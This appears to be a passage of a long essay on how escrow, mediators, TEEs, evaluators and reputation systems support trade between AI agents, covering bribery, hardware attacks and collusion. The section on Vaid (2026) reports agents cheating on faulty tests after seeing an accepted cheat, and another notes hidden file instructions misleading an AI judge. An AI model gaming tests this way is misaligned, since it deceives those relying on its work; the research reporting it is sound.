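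In a 2011 version of the paper, Hörner and colleagues found that mediation works better than direct talk when the conflict is intense or the private information is significant. In a laboratory version of the model, people were more honest with the mediator than with each other but settled no more often than they did without one, even when the mediator was a computer running the optimal program. The theory describes the most peaceful equilibrium, but the same rules also allow other equilibria.

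The mediator also has to send some strong pairs to an expensive hearing even though it knows that both agents would accept 50. A human mediator might give in and settle those cases too, and weak agents would soon learn to claim that they are strong. Both sides could more easily trust a program to send those pairs to a hearing if they had checked its code.

### When the buyer cannot judge the goods

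Filtering becomes harder when the secret is the quality of the goods. In *Optimal Mediation Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, Fan, Shen and colleagues model a seller that knows the quality of its goods, a buyer that does not, and a mediator that hears from each privately. Better goods cost more to produce. The mediator names prices and recommends whether to trade, but each side decides for itself.

Suppose a poor dataset costs 20 to produce and is worth 80 to the buyer, while a good one costs 100 and is worth 180. The mediator can't offer more for a good dataset, because the seller of a poor one would claim that it was good. If the mediator offers every seller 60, only sellers of poor datasets will trade. The buyer can therefore infer the quality of the data from the mediator's advice. It will pay at most 80 when advised to trade, because the data must be poor, and will want to buy at any price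 below 180 when advised not to trade, because the data must be good. It would follow both kinds of advice only if the price were at most 80 and at least 180, which is impossible.

Fan and colleagues prove that this happens generally in their model and call it an impossibility trilemma. A mediator can't do all three of the following: get honest reports, give advice that both sides want to follow, and convey information through that advice. If it does the first two, it can only recommend always trading or never trading.

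Under the paper's test of whether agents want to follow advice, an agent told not to trade must prefer not to, even if the other side were willing. But a trade needs both sides, so an agent that expects the other to refuse loses nothing by refusing too. Under a weaker test that lets the agent expect this refusal, the contradiction in the dataset example disappears.

They also find two solutions that work under the strict test. If high-quality and low-quality goods cost the seller the same, the mediator can recommend a trade whenever the quality is above some threshold. This fits a finished file, which costs almost nothing to send whatever its quality. The other solution is to give the mediator the power to block a trade, which an escrow holding the file would have. But a mediator that uses this power to maximise its own income lets low-quality goods through more often than high-quality ones,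 and sellers of the best goods may choose not to take part.

### Improving a deal after the price is fixed

Bargainers can reveal private information with less risk once the price no longer depends on it. A buyer that urgently needs a web address for a product launch hides its deadline while negotiating the price, but can reveal it once the price is agreed. In 1985, Howard Raiffa proposed a "post-settlement settlement", in which a neutral party hears from both sides after they reach a deal and suggests a better one, which replaces the first only if both accept.

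Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a language model, GPT-4.1, as a neutral party. The negotiators were 344 people, not AI agents, and each pair negotiated the sale of a fictional web address by text chat. In one group, the two members of each pair that reached a deal then talked to the model separately and in confidence, and the model drafted a revised agreement. Pairs in the control group kept their original deals.

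Of the 75 pairs that received a proposal and finished the study, 65 (87 percent) adopted it. In nine pairs only one side accepted, and in one pair neither did. The model left the price unchanged in 73 cases and lowered it in two. It mainly added terms on when and how to pay and who would handle the transfer. Every proposal contained terms other than price, compared with 16 percent of the same pairs' original deals.

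The control group had no proposal to accept or reject, so the 87 percent has no direct comparison, but both groups were surveyed. On a seven-point scale, people who had the mediator rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64, against 4.90 for the controls, and its fairness at 5.55 against 4.84. As Yang and Nyarko acknowledge, the controls had no interview, so part of the difference may come from the extra attention the mediator group received. The study also did not measure whether the new terms were worth anything to people, only what they said about the deals. Earlier software was less successful. In one study that Yang and Nyarko cite, 163 pairs had reached a deal that could have been better for both sides, and only 21 of them improved it.

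AI agents may gain less from such a mediator if they already remember to negotiate over deadlines and transfer fees. They may also be more guarded than the experiment's participants, who were told that they were not competing with their partner for the bonus. The mediator joined only after the parties had reached a deal, so it could not help with bargains that fail over price, which are the ones Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem concerns.

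### Showing the goods without giving them away

When private information is itself for sale, as with an invention or a dataset, a buyer can't tell what it is worth without seeing the details, and after seeing them, the buyer no longer needs to pay. Economists call this Arrow's disclosure problem, after Kenneth Arrow.

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, propose to solve it with AI agents in a TEE. (The title combines AI with NDA, a non-disclosure agreement.) The deal would go like this:

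1. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the seller gives its agent the details of the invention. Both agents run inside the TEE.
2. The seller's agent shows everything to the buyer's agent.
3. The agents agree on a price, or either of them ends the talks.
4. If they agree, the TEE releases the details to the buyer and the payment to the seller together. If not, it deletes everything.

A program can delete an agent along with everything it has learned, whereas a person can't be made to forget a secret. The language models also have to run inside the trusted execution environment (TEE), because an agent that sent its prompts to an outside provider would reveal the secret to that provider.

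Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the buyer's investment, and the seller could earn 40 from it alone. Without protection, the seller reveals nothing, keeps its 40, and the buyer gets 0. Inside the TEE, the agents can see that a deal would add 60, and Stephenson and colleagues assume that they share this equally. The seller gets 40 + 30 = 70, and the buyer pays 70 for something worth 100 and gains 30. In general, if the seller can realise a share α of the value alone, its share of the value in a deal is

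θ = (1 + α)/2

which is 0.7 when α is 0.4.

Real agents will misjudge some inventions. If the buyer's agent offers too little, the seller's agent can refuse, which leaves both sides as they were before the negotiation. If it offers too much, its budget cap limits the buyer's loss. In an example where the invention is worth between 0 and 1 and the seller's share is 0.6, a buyer without a budget cap breaks even when errors range up to 0.4 in either direction. With a cap, it can tolerate errors of up to 0.6.

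The cap would be harder to set in practice. In the model, the best cap equals the invention's value, but the buyer has to choose it before its agent has seen the invention. A fixed cap of 60 would protect the buyer from a large overpayment but would also block the deal at 70.

In the dataset trade, the buyer's agent could use the TEE to check every label before paying, without its principal getting a copy of the data. The agent could still make the mistakes that AI judges make, and hidden instructions in the file could mislead it.

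A seller could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that an invention has certain properties without sharing the details. The buyer then has to think of every question that matters, which is much easier when it can see the invention itself. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of a buyer that wants a forklift, receives proof that the item can lift 10,000 pounds and uses little petrol, and ends up with an elephant. A proof can also reveal too much, since rivals may benefit just from learning that something is possible.

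### Revealing a limit only if the other side does

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem assumes that agents can lie about their valuations and have no way to prove the true ones. If agents could prove their valuations, a mediator would not have to pay them to be honest. The theorem does not apply to Stephenson and colleagues' model because the seller's secret is the invention itself, which the buyer's agent can examine.

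An agent that can prove its private information may still lose by revealing it. A seller that proves its cost is 60, for example, can expect an offer of 61. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton addressed this problem in 2022 with conditional disclosure, in which an agent commits to reveal its private information only if the other agent has made a matching commitment. They proved that, under certain conditions and without a mediator, such commitments can support outcomes as efficient as if the agents had no private information.

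For the dataset, each agent could commit to prove its limit on the condition that the other does the same and is bound to trade at the midpoint. If the buyer's limit is 180 and the seller's is 60, the price is 120 and each side gains 60. If the limits are 100 and 60, they trade at 80, a deal that the midpoint procedure lost. Even if a TEE calculates the price and announces nothing else, each agent can work out the other's limit. A buyer with a limit of 180 that sees a price of 120 can tell that the seller's limit is 60, which matters if the two will bargain again.

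An agent must also be willing to take part. A seller with a cost of 60 might prefer to stay silent and pass for one with a cost of 110. But if sellers with high costs readily prove them, a buyer can assume that a seller that proves nothing has low costs.

Proving that the disclosed information is true is a harder problem. A seller might show bills for computing time, but no document can establish the buyer's figure of 180, which is its own estimate of how useful clean data will be. A TEE could prove that the buyer's agent has instructions to pay up to 120, but not that its principal would have refused to pay 180. A principal that expects its agent to reveal its limit can give it a lower one, so the principal bluffs instead of the agent and the theorem applies again. Conditional disclosure therefore works best for facts that leave evidence, such as costs, stock levels and the contents of a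 file.

### Attacks on the hardware

All of these designs fail if someone can look inside the TEE. The Airlock in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* relies on the same hardware protection.

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three physical attacks (Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail) on TEEs built into Intel and AMD processors. They placed a small circuit board between the processor and its memory, using equipment that cost about $50 to $1,000. The processors encrypted data in memory, but the same data in the same place always produced the same encrypted result, so an attacker could recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them.

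Two of the attacks recovered the key the processor uses to sign its statement of which program it is running. With that key, a dishonest host could forge the statement, use an unprotected computer to run a program that copies every secret, and still pass the check that a buyer or seller makes before sending its limit. Intel and AMD regard such physical attacks as outside what these TEEs are designed to stop.

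The attacker needs access to the machine, so who hosts it matters. A seller should not send an invention to a TEE in the buyer's office. A large cloud company is a safer host because it would risk its business by tampering with a customer's machine. But the agents must then trust the company as well as the hardware. Stephenson and colleagues suggest adding "proof of cloud" to guard against physical access.

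They also suggest splitting the secret among several TEEs from different providers, so that a certain number of providers would have to collude to read it. Each colluding provider would get only part of the proceeds and would risk a penalty if caught. This protects a secret only up to some value, above which the seller should reveal just part of the invention. The calculation depends on the chance of detecting a breach, and someone who reads the memory from outside may leave no trace. The calculation also covers only one secret at a time, whereas a stolen signing key could expose many deals.

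### Agents that cannot tell whether they are safe

A secure TEE is of little use if the agents in it behave as though it were insecure. An agent can judge where it is running only from the text it receives. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how ten language models respond to that text. Each model acted as an inventor's agent and answered questions from a possible investor. A judge model scored how much the agent revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

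| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a TEE | 0.30 |
| It is in a TEE, with no way to check | 0.45 |
| It is in a TEE, and the check passed | 0.47 |
| It is in a TEE, but the check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less when the check failed. A passed check had mixed effects. Disclosure by Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.24 to 0.64, GPT-5.2 hardly changed, and GPT-4o revealed 71 percent less than when it had only the claim. The second row is the most worrying for a seller, because an unsupported sentence that any dishonest buyer can write raised disclosure by almost half.

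None of the agents ran in a real TEE, and the check returned a simulated reply. Bottazzi and Park argue that this makes little difference, because a model sees only text either way. Their measure also assumes that an agent that feels safe will reveal more, but a model may hold back out of habit or as a bargaining tactic. Stronger models have since replaced most of those they tested.

An ordinary program can check the TEE's signed statement before the agent receives any secrets, so the model never has to decide whether to believe it. That would protect the seller from a false claim, though not from a forged signature. It also wouldn't stop an agent from withholding information when sharing it is safe. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.25 after a passed check, and an investor's agent that sees a quarter of an invention may offer little for it. To avoid this, the seller could have the program give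 the full details directly to the buyer's agent inside the TEE, so that the seller's agent negotiates only the price.

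## When the third party is bribed, biased or controlled by one side

A buyer and a seller that use a third party have to trust it instead of each other. An evaluator that decides whether to release a payment from escrow can take a bribe for that decision. Even an evaluator that takes no bribes may favor one side, because the seller owns it or because it depends on the buyer for its next job.

### What it takes to buy a verdict

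Suppose an evaluator approves work it knows to be bad in return for a bribe B. With probability p, someone detects this, and the evaluator loses its stake S and the fees F that it would have earned in future. If it keeps the bribe either way, it does better to stay honest when

p(S + F) > B

In the dataset trade, a seller with nothing to deliver would pay up to 100 for an approval. If the chance of detection is 10 percent and future fees are worth 100, the stake has to exceed 900, or nine times the price of the job. If nobody ever checks, the chance of detection is zero and no stake is large enough.

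Other bribes are possible in the same trade. A seller that could do the work would earn 40 honestly, so it would pay at most 60 to have skipped work approved, and a stake above 500 would prevent that. A buyer that has received a good file would pay up to 100 for a rejection, because the escrow would then return its money. The evaluator could also demand a payment from a seller that has done good work. That seller has already spent 60 and will lose the 100 if the file is rejected, so it might pay almost 100 for an approval it deserves. An audit would find nothing wrong with the approval, so the evaluator risks nothing unless the seller reports the demand.

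One stake often covers many jobs. An evaluator with a stake of 900 and 50 open jobs could sell all 50 verdicts for a total of 5,000 and lose at most 1,000 in stake and fees. The stake therefore has to grow with the amount of money the evaluator controls at any one time.

The economist Jean Tirole analysed this problem in 1986, using a firm in which a supervisor reports to the owner on a worker and can hide evidence but not forge it. He showed that the owner can do as well as possible with a contract that prevents bribery by paying the supervisor at least as much for revealing evidence as the worker would pay to hide it. The buyer of the dataset could similarly offer the evaluator slightly more than 100 for a list of duplicates left in the file, which anyone can check. This would work without a stake, and the buyer would rarely have to pay, because sellers that expected the offer would not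 cheat. It would not work for disputed labels, because the evaluator could invent errors to collect the reward.

Distrust usually limits bribery, because an evaluator could take a seller's money and reject the file anyway. Starting in 1997, Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort modelled collusion as a bargain between parties that hide information from each other, so bluffing can prevent corrupt deals as well as honest ones. Smart contracts remove part of this obstacle to bribery, because the seller can deposit the bribe in a contract that automatically pays the evaluator if the escrow records an approval.

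Such a contract could even let someone bribe a jury without paying anything. Suppose each juror earns 5 for voting with the majority and loses 10 for voting against it. A briber promises 16 to every juror who votes for the wrong side, payable only if the right side wins.

| | Right side wins | Wrong side wins |
|---|---|---|
| **Juror votes for the right side** | 5 | −10 |
| **Juror votes for the wrong side** | 6 | 5 |

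In 2015, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a way to bribe jurors who are paid for agreeing with the majority. The briber promises jurors who vote for the wrong side more than the usual reward if that side loses. Voting for the wrong side is then a dominant strategy, and if every juror follows it, the wrong side wins and the briber pays nothing. The attack works only if jurors believe that the briber has the money and care only about their own payoffs. Kleros pays its jurors for agreeing with the majority, but it also lets the losing side appeal to larger juries, so a briber would need to put up more money at each stage.

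### Cheating that no participant can see

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, studied an auctioneer that talks to each bidder privately. They call a deviation from the rules "safe" if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation, so no bidder can tell that the auctioneer broke the rules. An auction is credible if the auctioneer can't gain from any safe deviation.

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, which makes the format attractive for simple agents. But if the winner bids $100 and the next bid is $70, the auctioneer can charge $99, and the winner will assume that somebody bid that much. Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot.

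A confidential mediator could cheat in the same way. Suppose the buyer reports 180, the seller reports 60, and the rule sets the price at the midpoint, 120. The mediator tells the buyer that the price is 170, which would be right if the seller's cost were 160. It tells the seller that the price is 70, which would be right if the buyer's limit were 80, and keeps the difference of 100. This fraud fails if both agents can see a single payment on a blockchain. But a mediator that secretly works for the seller could still announce 170 to both, and the buyer would think it was dealing with a high-cost seller.

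Akbarpour and Li prove that no revenue-maximising auction in which only the winner pays can simultaneously be credible, make honest bidding a dominant strategy, and collect every bid in one sealed round. A first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid, is credible and takes one round, but bidders have to guess how far below their true value to bid.

An ascending auction is credible and simple but takes many rounds. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200, the minimum price is 100, and the last rival drops out at 120. The auctioneer could invent a rival and push the price to 130. But it knows only that the remaining bidder's value is between 120 and 200, so there is a one in eight chance that this bidder quits, leaving the auctioneer with no sale. Trying would bring in 130 × 7/8, or about 114, on average, which is less than the 120 from selling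 immediately. With sealed bids, the auctioneer would already know how much the bidder was willing to pay.

Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) showed in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* that even a first-price auction loses its credibility when it is designed to maximise revenue and the seller has a private cost. An ascending auction can still be credible in that case.

Blockchains offer a way around the trade-off. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes an auction by Matheus Ferreira and Matthew Weinberg that has all three properties for many distributions of bidders' values. Bidders publish locked bids and reveal them only after everyone has committed, so the auctioneer has to choose any fake bids before it knows the real ones. Later work showed that any public broadcast channel can replace the blockchain.

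### Four ways to control an evaluator

*SoK* describes four attacks on the evaluators that release escrowed payments. It lists the defences together, and the table pairs each attack with the defences that fit it best.

| Attack | How it would work | Defence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery | The seller privately pays for an approval | A stake that the evaluator loses for misconduct | Nobody detects the bribe or can prove it |
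| False identities | One operator registers many evaluators to improve its chance of selection | A committee large enough to outvote a dishonest minority | The false identities are the majority |
| Common ownership | The seller secretly runs the evaluator | Proof from a TEE that the evaluator is independent, and monitoring of its approvals | The hardware proves which program is running, not who profits from it |
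| Substitution | The seller sees an evaluator's assignment before the blockchain records it and gets its own evaluator in first | A random draw that comes with a proof that nobody chose the result | The draw is fair but the list is full of false identities |

Monitoring catches only careless evaluators. An honest evaluator that approves 80 percent of work on average would approve at least 85 out of 100 jobs about one time in eight by chance, so an evaluator with that average could sell five extra approvals without standing out. *SoK* lists evaluator collusion among its more speculative attacks, and the direct evidence for it comes from protocol documents, not known incidents.

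### What a public reputation is worth

The prospect of future fees can deter evaluators from cheating, as a stake would, without anyone locking up money, but only if clients can tell honest evaluators from corrupt ones. ERC-8004, a companion standard to ERC-8183, is meant to help by giving each agent an identity on a blockchain and letting others post ratings of it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected ERC-8004 records on three blockchains from the standard's launch in January 2026 to May 13, by which time it had 173,473 registered agents.

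| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

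Xiong and colleagues flagged groups of reviewers whose first funds came from the same source. An exchange or a platform that sets up wallets could fund many honest strangers, so a shared source doesn't prove fraud. But reviewers in the largest groups also moved from agent to agent posting the same scores and labels, which looks automated. At least 98.7 percent of the reviews on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task.

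The scores are easy to move because ERC-8004 accepts almost any number as a rating and its built-in summary takes a plain average. An attacker can move an average of n ratings from m to a target t with a single rating of (n + 1)t − nm. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. A cap of 100 would prevent that, but the median agent would still need only one more perfect rating to pass 90.

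ERC-8004's designers warn against relying on the unfiltered average and expect other services to screen the reviewers. Those services had not appeared by May. The standard also includes a validation registry, where evaluators could record independent checks of an agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues found no such registry in use on the three blockchains.

They recommend using medians, limiting the influence of any one source of funds, and accepting only ratings that come with proof of payment. Proof of payment would offer limited protection, because an operator can buy from itself. If fees are 1 percent, it could fake 1,000 in sales by paying 10 in fees.

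Even genuine ratings could mislead people who are choosing an evaluator, because a seller that bought an approval will rate the evaluator highly, while one that was fairly rejected may not. A more useful record would show how often independent checks confirmed the evaluator's verdicts. With such a record, reputation could deter large evaluators from taking bribes. If an evaluator expects 20,000 in future fees and would lose them all if caught, a 1 percent chance of detection means an expected loss of 200, which is more than a bribe of 100 would bring in. Reputation would deter a new evaluator less, because it has little to lose except its stake.

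The prospect of future fees can also bias an evaluator chosen by one side. The National Arbitration Forum, a US company, decided many thousands of debt cases between consumers and the lenders whose contracts named it as arbiter. In 2009, Minnesota's attorney general sued it, alleging that it hid its financial ties to debt collectors, and within days it agreed to stop hearing consumer cases. ERC-8183 similarly lets the buyer name the evaluator, so an evaluator that wants repeat business has a reason to favor the buyer by rejecting good work.

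### When the operator takes the money

Whoever holds money in escrow can steal it. In March 2015, the administrators of Evolution, an illegal online drug market, disappeared with an estimated $12 million in bitcoin that they had held in escrow for buyers. The administrators of another, Wall Street Market, took about $11 million in 2019 before German police arrested them. In 2024, Incognito Market kept its users' money and then threatened to publish records of their orders and messages unless they paid. A mediator that learns agents' secret limits could likewise threaten to reveal them unless the agents pay.

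Customers of these markets could hardly go to the police, and an agent trading anonymously might also have nobody to sue. Stealing the payments may also be more profitable than operating honestly. Suppose a marketplace takes a 3 percent commission and holds each payment for ten days. It always holds ten days' worth of sales, which equals 333 days of commission. An operator that expects to close within 11 months would make more by stealing the balance.

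If a contract needs signatures from any two of the buyer, the seller and the marketplace, the marketplace cannot take the money alone, but it can still take a bribe to sign with one side. A smart contract with no administrator also prevents simple theft if its code has no flaws.

### A vote by people who had placed bets

Users of the prediction market Polymarket have repeatedly accused the UMA token holders who settle its disputed bets of serving themselves. One dispute in March 2025 was over whether Ukraine would accept a minerals deal with the United States before April, a question on which users had traded about $7 million. No qualifying agreement existed, but someone proposed "yes", others challenged it, and the UMA vote upheld "yes" (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *The Oracle Is Not Enough*). One holder reportedly cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, a quarter of all the votes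 (ForkLog). Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against users' expectations but refused refunds (Web3 Is Going Just Great, *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*).

A quarter of the votes would not have been enough without other voters on the same side. Some of those voters may have been wrong or may have had bets of their own, but they also had a reason to follow large holders, because UMA penalises votes against the majority. A voter who expects a large holder to win may therefore be afraid to vote for the correct answer. A survey of prediction markets, also titled *SoK*, makes this point and reports that the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6 percent of votes and the 13 largest controlled more than 65 percent, enough to pass a decision.

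*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that UMA is supposed to be protected because buying control would cost more than an attacker could earn. But large holders already own their tokens, so they lose money only if the scandal lowers the token's price. Liu and colleagues point out that this loss is unrelated to the size of the bet and does not repay the victims. In the bribery condition, a successful attacker's chance of losing its stake is zero, because the vote itself defines the right answer. Raising the stake would therefore not help unless someone else could overrule the vote.

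The conflicts of interest have continued. In May 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* linked at least 60 percent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts (reported in Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*). In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome (The Defiant). The next month, nine token holders had half the voting power when a $345 million market on peace with Iran went into dispute (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). The dispute was over what "permanent" meant, so honest voters could have disagreed too. In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported a lawsuit alleging that the settlement process is open to manipulation.

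Most markets never reach a vote. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) found disputes in 2,358 markets, less than 1 percent of those settled through UMA. But an attacker can choose which markets to dispute, so the low dispute rate doesn't protect the most valuable ones.

Liu and colleagues propose that controlling a vote should require a stake at least as large as the possible gain from a false result. Anyone could post a bond to appeal, and a trusted reviewer could then use dishonest voters' stakes to compensate victims. In a simulation on past markets, the scheme also had to pay voters to take part. For 99 percent of the markets it accepted, this cost at most about $120 per market under baseline assumptions and less than $500 when checking the facts was expensive. The scheme still depends on the reviewer, who becomes the main target for bribes.

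### How one accepted cheat spreads

A corrupt or careless evaluator can also change how honest agents behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that correct code could not pass because one of the tests was wrong. Vaid told the agents not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete. Only 7 percent cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

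The evaluator's verdict affected how often agents copied a cheat. In one experiment, they copied an accepted cheat 96 percent of the time. This fell to 68 percent when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats still cheated. Vaid suggests that a visible cheat also shows agents a method that works.

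After a teammate warned about the faulty test, 20 percent of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent if it was labeled "accepted". If an evaluator takes a week to correct a mistake, other sellers may therefore have already copied the cheat it accepted.

The results depend heavily on the model and the setting. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The agents were also teammates with no honest way to pass, whereas a seller can get paid for cleaning a dataset well. Still, a marketplace could reduce the risk by keeping delivered files private and publishing only the verdicts. Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat from the record would stop others from copying it.

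### What protection costs

Audits and stakes can partly replace each other. Suppose an audit costs 20 and always finds a bought verdict, the evaluator's stake is locked for a week, and tying up money costs 10 percent a year. With a possible bribe of 100 and future fees worth 100, the costs per job are:

| Share of verdicts audited | Smallest stake | Cost of locking it up | Cost of audits | Total |
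|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4,900 | 9.4 | 0.4 | 9.8 |
| 5% | 1,900 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 900 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 400 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 100 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 10.2 |

At best, protection costs just under 4 percent of the price, which is affordable if the audits are always right. If the auditor checks one verdict in ten and errs 20 percent of the time, an honest evaluator has a 2 percent chance of losing its stake on each job, and a corrupt one has an 8 percent chance. Because the difference is only 6 percentage points, the stake and future fees together have to exceed 100 / 0.06, or about 1,667. An honest evaluator would lose an average of 33 per job to mistaken audits and would have to charge for it. Large stakes therefore suit work that an auditor can check almost with certainty. For labels that reasonable people dispute, a marketplace could confiscate the stake only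 after a pattern of bad verdicts, but an evaluator could then sell a few verdicts without losing its stake.

Choosing evaluators at random stops either side from picking a friendly one. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve on its own.

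Random assignment is less effective against bribes, because a seller could publish a standing offer to pay whichever evaluator is selected. It also needs a list of independent evaluators. A random draw from ERC-8004's reviewers on Base would mostly pick accounts that Xiong and colleagues flagged. Weighting the draw by stake would remove the advantage of registering many names, but the richest operator would then have the best chance of being selected.

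With three evaluators, a seller has to buy two votes, so it can offer at most 50 for each. Each evaluator would then need a stake of more than 400, but the three stakes would total more than 1,200 instead of 900, and the buyer would have to pay three fees. A panel helps most if evaluators can earn a reward for reporting a bribe offer, because the seller has to approach at least two of them and can't know which might report it.

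Competition lets clients leave a bad evaluator, but it also lowers fees, so an evaluator has less to lose by taking a bribe. If only the buyer chooses the evaluator, evaluators will compete to please buyers. Requiring both sides to agree on the evaluator reduces this bias but gives them one more thing to negotiate.

### Honest mediators that help sellers collude

A mediator can follow its rules and still harm people outside the deal. Suppose two sellers can each clean the dataset at a cost of 60. If they compete, they undercut each other until the price is close to 60 and they earn almost nothing. Now suppose they can delegate their pricing to a mediator. If both delegate, the mediator quotes 170 for each, and the buyer picks one at random. If only one delegates, the mediator quotes 60 for that seller, so the other gains nothing by staying out. Each seller therefore does at least as well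 by delegating, and earns 55 on average if both do. The buyer pays 110 more than it would if the sellers competed. If the data were worth only 150 to the buyer, it would not buy at all.

This is the same rule that produces cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and the mediator needs no bribe to apply it. Laffont and Martimort also modelled a colluding group as having a third party that arranges its side deals. Real cartels have hired third parties to help them collude. AC-Treuhand, a Zurich consultancy, organised meetings for chemical companies that were fixing prices, checked their sales figures against the agreed quotas and kept incriminating documents in its safe. The European Commission fined it €1,000 in 2003 for its part in one cartel and €348,000 in 2009 for its part in others. The EU's highest court upheld the later fine in 2015, although AC-Treuhand did not sell any of the chemicals.

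Software can play a similar role without anyone meeting. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that landlords used it to share private data and keep rents high. RealPage denied wrongdoing. A mediator in a TEE could make such arrangements harder to detect, because outsiders would see only two sellers that quote the same price. If the mediator were a smart contract with no operator, regulators could still fine the sellers that used it, but there would be no company running the mediator that they could search for evidence.

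## Whether a third party spares agents from modelling each other

An agent that trades with a stranger may have to predict whether the stranger will keep the deal, what terms it will accept, and what it will do outside the deal. In the dataset trade, the buyer might wonder whether the seller will check the labels, whether it would settle for 70 instead of 100, and whether it will sell the same clean copy to a competitor. The table shows how far each mechanism removes the need for these predictions, assuming the third party is honest.

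| Mechanism | Will it keep the deal? | What will it accept? | What will it do outside the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow with a reliable evaluator | Mostly removed | Remains | Remains |
| Wager, deposit or penalty contract | Removed if the other side follows its own interests | Remains | Remains |
| Card network or arbitration | Replaced by whether its principal can pay | Remains | Remains |
| Mediator that moves for both sides | Removed for the moves it makes | Remains if the agents must agree on a mediator | Remains |
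| Confidential mediator | Remains | Reduced | Remains |
| Posted price | Remains | Removed | Remains |
| Airlock with checked proofs | Removed for actions that would break the clauses | Remains | Removed only for the agent inside |

Even reliable escrow only limits the loss from a broken deal. A buyer that needs the data by Friday gets its payment of 100 back if the seller delivers nothing, but it still has no data, so it has a reason to find out which sellers finish on time.

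Agents must also agree on a mechanism before it can protect them, so each still has to propose terms the other will accept, as the models in the CoopEval experiments had to.

Conduct outside the deal is the hardest to cover, because most third parties monitor only the trade. The Airlock in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* covers the most, but it confines only the agent inside it, so the seller's principal could have a second agent resell the dataset. A contract could set a penalty for reselling, but someone would have to discover the sale and prove it.

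### Guarantees that hold against any counterpart

Some mechanisms protect an agent whatever the other side does. Delegating to Tennenholtz's mediator in the prisoner's dilemma is a dominant strategy, and the Airlock's guarantees hold for any agent.

The proofs for the wager and deposit contracts assume that each side does what pays best at every step. Suppose the price and the wager are both 100 and the arbiter errs 20 percent of the time. An honest buyer gains 80 from a seller that follows its own interests. But if a badly programmed seller delivers nothing and fights the complaint anyway, the buyer loses 40 on average. An honest seller gains 40 from a sensible buyer but only breaks even against one that complains about everything.

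The buyer gains on average by trading as long as fewer than two thirds of sellers are this stubborn, so it doesn't need to know which kind of seller it has met. A rough estimate of the share of stubborn sellers can replace a detailed model of one counterpart.

Under the wager contract, a seller can also gain by modelling buyers. A seller that can recognise buyers who never check their files earns 90 from them with the crude script, compared with 40 for careful work. Modelling brings no such gain with delegation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the best choice is the same against every counterpart.

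### The price of ignoring the other side's limits

A mediator could also spare agents from predicting each other's limits. Its rule would have to need no subsidy, never leave either agent worse off, and make it best for each agent to report its limit honestly whatever the other's limit is. In 1987, Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson showed that only posted prices meet these conditions if the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, as Hartline (2026) explains in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*. With a posted price, the mediator names a price without asking for either agent's limit, and the agents trade if both accept.

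*The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) contains a short proof for rules that don't use chance. Suppose a rule lets a seller with a cost of 60 trade with a buyer that values the data at 100, and a seller with a cost of 140 trade with a buyer that values it at 180. Now suppose the first seller meets the second buyer.

1. The rule must let them trade, because otherwise the buyer would claim a value of 100.
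2. The buyer can pay at most 100, because it would otherwise make the same claim to get a lower price.
3. The seller must receive at least 140, because it would otherwise claim a cost of 140.
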